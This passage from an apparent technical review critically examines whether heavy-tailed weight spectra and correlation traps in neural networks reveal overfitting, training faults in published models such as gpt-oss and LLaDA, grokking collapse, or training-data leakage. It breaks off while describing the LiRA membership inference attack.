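To connect the free energy with heavy tails, the researchers needed a formula for the whole spectrum. In a random matrix, neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, which keeps the spectrum within the edges of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model weakens this repulsion, so the eigenvalues spread further out. The parameter κ controls the strength of the repulsion, and β sets the scale. If both grow in proportion, the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur curve. The model's tail eventually falls off exponentially, so it is not an exact power law and has no exponent alpha.

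The researchers define heaviness as h = κ/β. For spectra whose smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, they prove that for any given κ, one value of h minimises the free energy. With h at that value, the free energy falls as κ grows.

They then followed these parameters during training. In ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, κ stayed nearly constant while h fell, and test error was lowest when h reached its predicted best value. They conclude that h measures underfitting and overfitting in image models.

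This result is weaker than it looks. When κ is constant, changing β multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so h follows the size of the weights rather than the shape of the spectrum, and alpha would not change. The researchers also set the regulariser c from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, which by construction places the best value of h at that epoch. A steady change in the size of the weights is then enough to make the free energy fall before that epoch and rise after it. When they recomputed c at each epoch, the correlation with test error was very poor. They list the need to tune c afterwards as a limitation.

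In the language models Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, by contrast, h was close to its best value from early in training, and κ rose as test error fell. The correlations between the last layer's free energy and test error were 0.986 and 0.965, and they did not depend on using test results to set c. However, many quantities that change steadily during training would also correlate with a falling error. Most of the query and key matrices in Pythia-12B's attention modules also showed a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

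In the case the theorem covers, raising κ while keeping h at its best value moves the spectrum towards the random curve. So even where the theory works best, it does not predict that a language model improves as the tail of its spectrum becomes heavier.

### Heavy tails from training noise

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Hodgkinson, who is also a co-author of the Bayesian paper, and Mahoney studied the effect of this randomness. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, start with linear regression, where each update has the form

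new w = A × w + B

For a single weight, A is 1 minus the step size times the average squared input in the batch. Both A and B vary from batch to batch. Most earlier analyses focused on the noise that B adds, but multiplying by A can produce a power law on its own.

Suppose A is 2 in a fifth of the updates and ½ in the rest. The weight usually shrinks, but five doublings in a row, which have a 1 in 3,125 chance, make it 32 times larger. The tail exponent a is the positive number for which the average of A^a is 1. Here it is 2, because 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × (½)² = 1. With this exponent, doubling a threshold makes the weight about a quarter as likely to exceed it. If doublings happen in only a ninth of the updates, the exponent is 3 and the tail is lighter.

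The exponent depends on the step size, the batch size and the spread of the data. Larger batches average out the differences between examples, so A varies less. Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend the result to other training algorithms and to non-linear models, under certain conditions. They also argue that the noise is useful, because occasional large jumps help the algorithm move from a poor solution to a better one. Heavy tails could then occur alongside good performance because both result from the same noise, even if the tails themselves do not improve accuracy.

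In the experiment with a small AlexNet, the spectrum became heavier-tailed as the batch size fell, which fits this account. But test accuracy generally also rose, so the result fits SETOL equally well.

The theorem also concerns the sizes that weights reach over a long run of training at a constant step size, while WeightWatcher measures the eigenvalues of one finished matrix. In most trained layers, the heavy tail in these eigenvalues comes from how the weights are arranged, which the theorem does not describe.

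### Observations that would separate the explanations

The training-noise explanation and SETOL make different predictions for networks with the same test accuracy but different training settings. If noise produces the tails, alpha should change with the batch size, and the tails should weaken or vanish when every update uses the whole dataset. If SETOL is right, well-trained layers should approach an alpha of 2 regardless of the settings.

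Martin's comparison of two training algorithms on MNIST comes close to such a test. After 20 passes through the data, networks trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer algorithm, had similar accuracy, but the second layer's alpha was approaching 2 with AdamW and was about 4 with Muon, so alpha then depended more on the algorithm than on the accuracy. Over 500 passes, however, alpha drifted towards 2 in all the Muon layers while accuracy rose slowly, as SETOL would predict.

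Training on random labels gives another test of the noise account. In linear regression, A depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so random labels should leave the tail exponent unchanged. In Loftus's MNIST networks, however, alpha was clearly higher with random labels than with correct ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the account, though in a deep network the labels can also affect the multiplicative noise.

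SETOL and the Bayesian account differ most clearly in how they treat small eigenvalues. Alpha depends only on the tail, whereas the free energy depends on the whole spectrum. If the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the tail starts at 2, alpha is 2.44 whatever the smallest eigenvalue is. Lowering that eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 raises the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean from 1.33 to 3.9, which makes the free energy much higher. A researcher could train many networks on one dataset until they fit it, select those whose last layers have the same alpha, and check whether the ones with lower free energy do better on new data. The torchvision comparison does not settle this, because it ranks models by each measure without holding the other fixed.

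## What faults have spectra shown in published models?

Several research groups have found unusual spectra in published models and suggested that training or compression went wrong. An unusual spectrum is a fault only if it makes the model worse, and few of the groups tested whether it did. The two oldest cases, a compressed image classifier and the first GPT language model, come from the 2021 survey of public models. The later cases are large language models with public weights. Only one group, studying a language model called LLaDA, altered the network to see how the anomaly affected it.

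### A compressed ResNet20

Martin and colleagues introduced the idea of scale collapse with ResNet20, a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They compared versions of the model from Distiller, Intel's package for compressing networks, before and after group regularisation. This method penalises weights in groups, such as all the weights of one filter, and pushes whole groups towards zero so that a developer can delete them.

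Accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs fell from 91.45% to 91.02%, which is 43 more errors. The drop is not much larger than the standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 99.67% of photographs, down from 99.75%. Most developers would accept such losses to get a smaller network.

In the survey's main results, more accurate ordinary ResNets had smaller spectral norms, but here the original network was more accurate than the compressed one and had larger norms on average. Martin and colleagues attribute this to a sharp change in the scale of a few layers, but they describe the change in two incompatible ways. They first write that several compressed layers have unexpectedly small norms, and later that compression spuriously increased the norms of two convolutional layers. The averages fit the first description better, because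 an increase in two layers would by itself have made the compressed network's average larger. Their general definition of scale collapse covers both increases and decreases.

Alpha is mixed evidence about the effect of the same compression step. The average alpha was lower before compression, which agrees with the slightly higher accuracy. But two layers of the original network had alphas far above 6, and the compressed network had no such layers. Martin and colleagues present this case as an example of how compression may break a model, but they also conclude that the original had at least two undertrained layers and that compression improved them.

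They did not test whether the changed norms did any harm. Harm is doubtful because ResNets normally follow each convolutional layer with batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. Making all the weights of such a layer ten times larger therefore has almost no effect on the network's predictions once the normalisation has adjusted. Comparing the two versions on blurred photographs, or after further compression, would have been more informative. The spectra revealed a change that accuracy did not, but the only measured harm was the 0.43-point drop in accuracy.

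### GPT and GPT2-small

The second case compares OpenAI's first GPT model with GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model. Both have 12 layers. Martin and colleagues averaged each measure over 49 weight matrices per model, excluding the embeddings. Smaller values should indicate the better model.

| Average over the weight matrices | GPT | GPT2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Log Frobenius norm | 1.64 | 2.04 |
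| Log spectral norm | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Weighted alpha | 7.01 | 9.62 |
| Log alpha-norm | 7.28 | 9.87 |

All four measures rank GPT above GPT2-small, although GPT2-small writes much better text. Plain alpha correctly ranks GPT2-small higher. GPT's matrices fall into two groups, one with an alpha of about 4 at every depth and another with an alpha that rises to 12 in the later layers. In GPT2-small, alpha stays near 3.5 in the first group and rises only slightly in the second, to no more than 6.

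Weighted alpha fails because of its norm component. Dividing a model's weighted alpha by its average log spectral norm removes most of the effect of scale and leaves an average alpha in which layers with large norms count for more. This average is about 4.1 for GPT and 3.8 for GPT2-small, which ranks them correctly. GPT2-small's average is about 7% lower, but its log norm is 48% higher, so its weighted alpha is higher. GPT's 4.1 is surprisingly low for a model with so many high alphas. The layers with high alphas must contribute little to the average, probably because they are the ones with unusually small norms. If so, weighted alpha gives the least weight to the layers that look worst.

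Martin and colleagues attribute GPT's spectra to poor training. They write that OpenAI trained it on a "deficient" dataset because of concerns about misuse, and that this left it "interesting but not fully functional". They cite no source for this, and they seem to confuse two models. OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2, not the first GPT, over such concerns in 2019. The training data did differ, though "deficient" is Martin and colleagues' description. OpenAI trained the first GPT on a collection of books and GPT-2 on a larger collection of web pages.

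Besides being trained on more data, GPT-2 has a larger vocabulary (50,257 tokens instead of 40,478), accepts texts twice as long, and normalises its signals at a different point in each layer. The change in normalisation could easily affect the scale of the weights. The comparison therefore can't show that too little data caused the small norms or the high alphas.

This is still the clearest example of a weaker model that could be identified from alpha but not from the norms. But it is only one pair of models, and the researchers knew which was better before they looked at the weights. They did not retrain or replace the layers whose alpha was near 12, so their work does not show whether those layers made GPT's text worse.

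The larger GPT-2 models also show that a better model can have more layers that look undertrained, which makes a high alpha harder to interpret. As the models grew and improved, the peak of the distribution of alphas moved down towards 2, but the number of unusually high alphas rose. Martin and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest, plausibly, that the larger models could have used more training data than OpenAI gave them.

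### How alpha changes with depth

Martin and colleagues proposed the idea of correlation flow to explain why a good model might have a low alpha in almost every layer. They reasoned that a network works well if information about its input passes easily from layer to layer. They had no data to run through the networks, so they assumed that good flow shows up in the weights as small alphas that stay stable with depth.

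Of the three families of image classifiers in the survey, ResNets fit this idea best. Deeper ResNets, which are also more accurate, have a longer stretch of layers with alpha near 2. But alpha rises in the last few layers of ResNets, more steeply than in VGG networks.

VGG networks fit less well, because their alphas rise through the convolutional layers. Making the network deeper mainly continues this rise, so the later convolutional layers have higher alphas in the deepest VGG than in the shallowest. Yet the deepest VGG is the more accurate of the two, despite its worse pattern of alphas.

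DenseNets have the most erratic pattern, even in their early and middle layers. Martin and colleagues infer that the design has too many connections, which dilute the useful interactions and leave many layers poorly optimised. The matrices' shapes could also be responsible. Each DenseNet layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so many of the weight matrices become longer and thinner with depth, and such matrices tend to have higher alphas even before training. Separating the two explanations would require correcting for shape or removing some of the connections and retraining.

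Alpha varies with the type of matrix as well as its depth. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which uses alpha to set a separate learning rate for each layer of a language model, reports heavier tails in the query and key matrices of attention modules than in the feed-forward and embedding matrices. GPT's two groups of alphas may partly reflect such differences. A plot of alpha against depth should therefore have a separate line for each type of matrix.

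Martin and Hinrichs extended the layer-by-layer comparison to larger language models. In Falcon-40b, every layer had an alpha between 2 and 6. In Llama-65b, many layers had alphas above 6 and a few had alphas below 2. They suggest that when some layers fail to learn, others compensate and become overloaded, which pushes their alphas below 2. In a small network with few trainable weights, they produced a very heavy tail in the layer that did most of the learning, so the mechanism is possible. They also conclude that Llama-65b performs worse than it could, but they base this on the alphas, not on a comparison of the two models' answers.

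### Low alphas in gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two language models with public weights, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Prakash and Martin ran WeightWatcher on both and found what they call a significant and unusual number of layers with an alpha below 2, their threshold for overfitting. They also mention correlation traps in these models but do not show them. They suggest the anomalies "may hurt LLM performance in unpredictable ways".

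The evidence consists of a histogram for each model and a short remark at the end of a paper about much smaller networks. In one of those networks, alpha fell below 2 as test accuracy collapsed, which is why Prakash and Martin regard low values as a warning. They did not test the behaviour of gpt-oss or report the share of layers with an alpha below 2. The normal share is also uncertain. Martin and Hinrichs write that such layers are very infrequent, but 10% to 20% of the matrices in the earlier survey of public models had an alpha below 2. The traps are not decisive evidence, because Martin and Hinrichs do not claim that every trap harms generalisation. Some may come from a harmless shift in the average weight.

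Reports of how the GPT-OSS models behave are mixed. Morph's *GPT-OSS (120B and 20B)*, a vendor's guide that repeats OpenAI's figures, reports that the larger model scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review of early users' reports, calls both models clearly good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for. It also describes many complaints about other tasks, including tool use, and says the models know little about the world.

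An overfitted model might score high on benchmarks and perform poorly elsewhere, but so would a model whose developer concentrated on reasoning problems, even if no layer was overfitted. The review also warns that many users had set the models up incorrectly. None of this connects the complaints to the layers with low alphas, and a prediction of unpredictable harm is almost impossible to refute. A proper test would reduce the largest singular values in the low-alpha layers and measure whether the model improved on new tasks, with the same change to layers with normal alphas as a control.

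The number format of the release is another complication. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* describes both models as mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion per token. According to a passage of the model card that Kellogg (2025) quotes, OpenAI did the later stages of training with the experts' weights in a compressed format called MXFP4. This format uses 4.25 bits per weight, because each weight takes 4 bits and every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale.

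Rounding to so few bits adds an error to each weight. If the errors are independent, they increase all the eigenvalues of a long matrix by roughly the same amount, so the small ones grow most in proportion. For example, a tail with eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has an alpha of 1.96, and adding 0.1 to each eigenvalue raises alpha to 2.01. Independent rounding errors should therefore raise alpha slightly, so they are unlikely to explain values below 2.

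The real rounding errors may not be independent, however, because weights in a block share a scale and OpenAI continued training with the rounding in place. The software also has to unpack the format correctly before computing a spectrum. Prakash and Martin discuss neither issue, and they do not say which layers had the low alphas. Analysing the attention matrices separately would help, because only the experts use the MXFP4 format. If the low alphas are mainly in the attention matrices, the format is not the cause, but the naturally heavier tails of query and key matrices might be.

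### A low alpha with a behavioural test

The evidence is much better for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model with an almost identical design. Alpha was very low in LLaDA's early layers and varied much less across Llama's layers. They interpret this as relative overtraining of LLaDA's early layers.

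They then ran text through both models and recorded their internal signals. In the first half of LLaDA, a single channel (one of the thousands of numbers that each layer passes on) dominated at every position in the text and was up to five times as strong as the next strongest. As a result, several early layers produced nearly identical outputs.

To find out what this channel did, Conzelmann and colleagues removed it and tested the model on a small set of questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They did the same with Llama's strongest channel. They also compressed both models, first by storing the weights with 3 bits each and then by deleting half of the weights. They compared two schedules for deleting that half. One deleted about 58% of the weights in the first layer, falling gradually to 42% in the last, and the other did the reverse.

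| Change to the model | LLaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after removing the strongest channel | 83%, then 0% | 83%, then 79% |
| Change in GSM8K accuracy with 3-bit weights | −1.8% | −64.7% |
| Effect of deleting more from early layers instead of late ones | +8.4% | −8.4% |

Without its dominant channel, LLaDA answered a question about the price of glasses by repeating the word "buy". The low alphas were in a part of the network that depended on this channel, which ordinary accuracy did not reveal. But the dependence was not a defect in any of these tests, and LLaDA tolerated compression far better than Llama. Its early layers also tolerated losing more weights than its late ones, except in one test with 70% of the weights deleted. A user who took the low alphas as a sign of damage and chose Llama instead would have ended up with the model that compresses worse.

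Conzelmann and colleagues found the channel by running the model on 128 passages of text, not from the spectrum. They also trained two models with 160 million weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, one as a diffusion model and one as an ordinary model. They conclude from this pair that the diffusion objective, rather than an accident in LLaDA's training, produces the unusual layers and the tolerance of compression. They call the early layers overtrained, but the tests in the table do not show that shorter training would have improved LLaDA.

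A design choice can also change alpha without improving the model. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, replacing the usual normalisation with fixed bounds on the signals lowered alpha at every model size tested, up to 1.3 billion weights. For the smallest models, with 64 million weights and only a million tokens of training text, the average alpha fell from 5.37 to 3.14, but the share of layers with an alpha below 6 was 77.6% with either design. An unusual alpha in a new type of model may therefore reflect its design or training objective more than its quality, so it should be compared with the alphas of models of the same type.

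### Anomalies that a fine-tuned model inherits

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of others, and their spectra largely reflect the base model. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) used rank correlations to compare the patterns of alpha in models derived from several base models with about 7 billion weights. The models clustered clearly by base model, despite differences in their later fine-tuning. The LLaDA study also examined DREAM-7B, another diffusion model, whose developers started from the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. DREAM-7B's layers resemble one another in almost the same pattern as Qwen's, and it does not share LLaDA's collapsed early layers.

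If a layer of a fine-tuned model has an alpha of 1.7 or 9, the value may come from the base model. The user can check by computing alpha for the same layer of the base model. If the values match, the anomaly is inherited, and any experience with the base model is relevant to whether it does harm. If they differ, the change happened during fine-tuning or a later compression step. The clusters can also help a user identify an unknown base model. But if fine-tuning barely changes the pattern of alphas, a fault it introduces may barely change the pattern either, making the fault hard to detect this way.

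## Can the weights show that a model has stopped generalising?

Prakash and Martin based their warning about gpt-oss on much smaller networks, which they trained far longer than usual. Test accuracy rose late in training and then fell, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They argue that a user could detect this fall from the weights alone, mainly by counting correlation traps and, less reliably, by checking alpha.

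### Grokking and the collapse after it

Researchers call the late rise in test accuracy grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described it in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. The networks first memorise their training examples while test accuracy stays near chance. Much later, test accuracy climbs, sometimes to 100%. This takes more training when the dataset is smaller.

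*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay in generalising by the size of the weights. When plotted against the norm of all the weights, the training loss is L-shaped, staying low above a certain norm, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalises only once its weights have shrunk into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules.

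Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, speeds up the shrinking. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a small network generalised after about 10,100 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and about 2,300 with 0.1. At 0.3 or more, the weights shrank almost to zero, the first layer collapsed to an effective rank of 1, and test accuracy stayed at chance. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a similar pattern for addition modulo 10, where 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0.

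Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, kept training after test accuracy rose and found that it later fell, which they named anti-grokking. Varma and colleagues had already made networks stop generalising by retraining them on a smaller dataset with weight decay. In anti-grokking, the dataset stays the same, and test accuracy falls most without weight decay.

A network that has not yet generalised and one that no longer does can both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Prakash and Martin claim that the two networks' weights differ.

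### How shuffling exposes a correlation trap

To count a layer's correlation traps, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of its weight matrix, computes the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of that spectrum. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that lies above the law's upper edge by more than the small distance that chance can move the largest eigenvalue. The count can change slightly from one shuffle to the next.

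Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so an eigenvalue that stays large must come from the values. Either their average has shifted away from zero, or a few of them are very large.

The effect of a shifted average is easy to calculate. Take a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1 and mean 0. The upper edge of its spectrum is 4. Now add 0.1 to every entry. The added part is a constant table, which stretches only one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. Its singular value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and squaring this and dividing by N = 1,000 gives an eigenvalue of

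s = 100² / 1,000 = 10

The random part raises it a little further. For a square matrix with unit variance, the eigenvalue of the sum is

(1 + s)² / s = 11² / 10 = 12.1

This is three times the edge, although a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would hardly show in a histogram of the weights. Shuffling the weights cannot remove the effect of the shift, because the shift adds the same amount to every weight.

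The formula applies only when s is greater than 1. A smaller shift produces no separate eigenvalue. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) proves that this threshold is sharp for a wide class of random matrices. In the example, the mean has to exceed about 0.032. In a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix the threshold is only 0.01, so a very small shift can create a trap in the large layers of language models. Martin and Hinrichs note that such a shift may be harmless, since nothing in training controls the mean directly, and suggest subtracting the mean.

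A shifted mean produces only one trap per layer. Several traps in one layer require unusually large entries. Prakash and Martin prove that an entry of size a guarantees an eigenvalue of at least a²/N, wherever the shuffle puts that entry. In the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a single entry of 70 would give an eigenvalue of at least 4.9, which is above the edge.

### Ten million steps on 1,000 digits

The main experiment uses a network with three weight matrices and 200 units in each hidden layer. Prakash and Martin trained it on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000 test images. They made the starting weights eight times larger than usual, which encourages grokking, and used no weight decay. Training lasted ten million steps of 200 images each, or two million passes through the training set, and took about 11 hours on one graphics card.

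The network fitted its training images within about 100,000 steps. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then fell. The table gives average values at three points, for the main experiment and for a control with a weight decay of 0.01. The trap counts at the peak come from the 2026 papers.

| Measure | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps (peak) | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
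| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean of 7.5 traps has a standard deviation of 5.6, so the number varied a lot. The alpha of 0.9 is also a rough figure. The simple formula for alpha cannot give a value below 1, so the software must have fitted a power law with an upper limit. An alpha this low mainly shows that the spectrum no longer has an ordinary tail.

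Large entries probably explain the traps. After the fall, the most extreme weight in the first layer was about −14.8, roughly 90 times the layer's initial standard deviation of about 0.165. If most of the other weights kept their original spread, that weight alone guarantees an eigenvalue of about 10, in units where the edge is 2.3. Prakash and Martin also write that traps involve a large shift in the average weight, but one entry of −14.8 among 156,800 moves the average by only about 0.0001.

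In the control, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it for a long time, but traps still appeared. The second layer had one trap in each network, although one network lost much of its accuracy and the other kept most of it. Prakash and Martin emphasise that weight decay produced a smaller fall in accuracy and fewer traps, and the first layer did have fewer. But someone who found two traps in a downloaded model could not tell from this experiment whether it had lost 2 points of accuracy or 30.

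The size of the fall is unclear. The February 2026 paper describes test accuracy as falling back to chance, which is 10% for ten digits, but the caption of its main figure gives 0.5. In a second run with a different weight scale, accuracy averaged 89% in the best phase and 62% afterwards, so the network had lost much of its ability to generalise, but by no means all of it. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, May 2026) describes a substantial drop rather than a fall to chance.

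### The measures that missed the fall

Prakash and Martin compared alpha and traps with four measures that other researchers had used to follow grokking:

- The norm of all the weights kept rising throughout the main run, both while accuracy improved and while it fell.
- Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are nearly inactive on the training images. It had similar values at peak accuracy and late in the collapse.
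- Absolute weight entropy measures how the sizes of the weights are spread. It fell sharply during the collapse, although earlier work had linked a sharp fall to better generalisation.
- Local circuit complexity measures how much the network's outputs change when someone sets 10% of its weights to zero. It stayed low, which should be a good sign.

The norm did better in the second run than this list suggests. It averaged 17.5 before the network generalised, 16.8 in the best phase and 27.6 afterwards, so it changed markedly only when accuracy fell. But a user with one finished network cannot tell that 27.6 is high, because the normal value depends on the network's size and starting weights. The trap count has an advantage over the norm because its expected value is zero for any network with well-behaved weights.

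Large entries cause most of the traps, but Prakash and Martin reject simply looking at the largest weights because any cutoff would be arbitrary and would depend on the model's design. The Marchenko–Pastur edge provides a cutoff for deciding whether an eigenvalue is unusual, but it does not measure how much harm the eigenvalue does.

### Whether the warning comes early

A warning sign is most useful to a developer if it appears before accuracy falls. Whether there is evidence that traps do this depends on which of the published counts are right. For the run without weight decay, Prakash and Martin's 2025 table lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy. But according to the text beside it, neither layer had any before the fall, and an appendix lists none for the first layer at the peak. Both 2026 papers list zero for both layers.

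If the original table is right, traps appear when the network's accuracy is at its peak. They could then serve as an early warning, but they would also flag a good network. The second layer's count would be useless because it would be 1 at the peak and still 1 nine million steps later. If the later tables are right, a network at its peak has no traps, and they appear only as accuracy falls or shortly before. Traps may then give a short warning, since a plot of the second layer that Prakash and Martin label "right before collapse" already contains a large one. They do not say how many steps of warning it would give.

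The evidence for alpha is weaker. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that alpha fell below 2 before and during the fall in accuracy. In February 2026, they placed the drop in alpha just after the fall in accuracy, although elsewhere in the same paper they still call alpha an early warning. At peak accuracy, alpha averaged 2.9, although they say the theory predicts 2, and neither layer's alpha was below the threshold.

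A developer with a test set needs neither measure, because they can see test accuracy fall. They could then stop training or go back to the weights saved at the peak. The method is useful mainly to users without suitable test data.

Such a user usually has only one set of weights, though, and cannot watch the numbers change. They would also need the method to catch a network that never generalised, such as the MNIST network at 100,000 steps. That network had memorised its training images and its test accuracy was still low, but it would have passed both checks because it had no traps and its alphas of 5.0 and 2.9 were within the usual range of 2 to 6.

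### Modular addition, where alpha rose

The second network is a one-layer Transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. As with the first network, Prakash and Martin trained it far past the point where it generalised. The table shows accuracy averaged over several checkpoints in each phase, and alpha and the number of traps averaged over the network's eight weight matrices.

| Measure | Before generalising | Best phase | After the fall |
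|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Alpha | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

The traps behaved as they did on MNIST, with between three and seven in every matrix after test accuracy fell. Alpha moved in the opposite direction, rising almost to its level before the network generalised, so it could not distinguish the two phases with poor test accuracy.

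The threshold of 2 gives the wrong answer here. Four of the eight matrices had an alpha below 2 when the network was at its best, but after the fall all eight were between 3.1 and 5.1. (Prakash and Martin write that some layers fell below 2 in the last phase, but their table shows none.) A user who applied the standard ranges would have rejected the good network as overfitted and accepted the damaged one.

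Prakash and Martin attribute the rise to the traps and a pile-up of eigenvalues near zero, which shorten the tail of the spectra and distort the fit. They therefore call alpha unreliable in this phase. They also argue that the network forgot what it had learned rather than memorising individual examples.

Their analysis of the network's internal rule partly supports this. Networks that learn modular addition usually represent each number as a combination of waves with a few frequencies. In the best phase, six frequencies (three mirror-image pairs) held about 89% of the energy in the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a list of values. After the fall, the same six were still the strongest but held only about 12%. Their share also fell from about 89% to about 14% in the keys, the lists of values by which the attention module compares positions in the input. The network seems to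 have kept parts of the rule while other patterns came to outweigh it.

The May 2026 paper adds an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learns invented facts and has to combine them in pairs. For example, from "A's teacher is B" and "B's employer is C", it should infer that C employs A's teacher. Traps appeared at about the time the test loss reached its minimum, and test accuracy later fell. This happened with a small weight decay of 0.001, so the collapse can occur even when some weight decay is used. Prakash and Martin also counted traps in the gpt-oss models, but they call those counts screening evidence only.

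### What happens when someone removes a trap

The correlation between traps and falling accuracy does not show that traps cause the fall, but experiments on MNIST give some direct evidence that they affect behaviour. During training, the direction that the first layer amplified most strongly changed from noise to a smooth ring and then to a shape like a digit, which suggests that the layer had stored a typical example. When Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of the test images, the damaged network assigned most of them one of a few labels, especially 5. Given random noise, it answered 5 almost every time, with nearly constant confidence. Replacing one trap's direction in the first layer with a random vector greatly reduced this bias.

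However, removing traps does not generally repair a network. Most removals changed very little or lowered test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, and a few helped slightly. When Prakash and Martin removed a trap and resumed training, the trap usually came back. The large weights therefore often carry something the damaged network still uses.

To sort harmless traps from harmful ones without test data, Prakash and Martin propose a further check:

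1. Replace one trap with a suitable random vector.
2. Feed random inputs to the original network and the altered one. For a language model these are random sequences of tokens, and for the MNIST network random pixel values.
3. Compare the two sets of output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ.

Within each network Prakash and Martin tested, removing the traps with high scores changed test accuracy the most. But the score doesn't show whether removing a trap would raise or lower accuracy, so a user would still need test data to find out. They call a trap harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so a component that the network depends on also counts as harmful. The scores also can't be compared between models.

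### Traps and low alphas produced on purpose

Martin and Hinrichs had already induced a trap while testing SETOL. They trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units on MNIST, using learning rates from 0.01 to 0.32 and five seeds for each. Test error fell as the learning rate rose and was lowest at 0.16, where the shuffled first layer had no trap. At 0.32, one eigenvalue of the shuffled layer was clearly outside the random range, the layer's alpha fell below 2, and the errors rose sharply. Reducing the batch size to one image had almost the same effect on alpha and the errors.

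Training error rose along with test error, so this failure differed from anti-grokking. The network had not overfitted in the ordinary sense, and its developer would have noticed the problem from training accuracy alone. A learning rate that is too high can also damage a network in many ways at once, and Martin and Hinrichs did not remove the trap to see whether the network recovered. They say a trap may be either a cause or a consequence of a low alpha.

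They then produced low alphas without an extreme learning rate, by overloading one layer. They call a layer with an alpha below 2 over-regularised. First they froze every layer except the first, which holds about 88% of the network's weights. As training continued, test error fell nearly linearly with alpha until alpha reached 2. Below 2, test error fell more slowly, and training error reached zero at an alpha of about 1.7. The change of slope is good evidence that the threshold at 2 marks a real change in this network's training. But test error was still falling, so an alpha of 1.8 here indicated smaller gains from training and no loss of generalisation.

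Martin and Hinrichs also trained only the much smaller second layer, which has about 30,000 weights, half the number of training images. Its alpha fell to about 1.5 and then rose, while test error continued to fall for a while, to a minimum of just over 3%. After that the power-law tail broke up, and networks with different seeds ended at different alphas. Martin and Hinrichs compare this to hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. In one training run, alpha passed through 1.7 twice, and test error was higher while alpha was falling than while it was rising. They conjecture that alpha would settle at 2 after perhaps thousands more passes through the data, but they did not train the networks long enough to find out.

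## Can the weights show that a model would leak its training data?

In the MNIST network that stopped generalising, the first layer's strongest direction came to look like a digit, so weights can hold visible traces of training data. If the data were medical records, such traces could put patients' privacy at risk. Researchers usually measure this risk with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a model was trained only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

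The strongest attacks require many extra models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) tested whether WeightWatcher's measures could serve as a substitute that needs less computation. Some of the measures correlated with the attack's success, but the results are not yet reliable enough to clear or reject a model.

### How an accurate model can expose individual records

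The simplest attack guesses that examples with a low loss were in the training data, because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. On an equal mix of training photographs and others, the guesses were right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the guesses should be most reliable, only 48% came from the training data. Some photographs are so easy to classify that a good network has a low loss on them even if it wasn't trained on them.

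Their own attack, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), allows for this by treating each record separately:

1. Train many comparison models, known as shadow models, on random halves of similar data, so that half of them have seen the record.
2. Take the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
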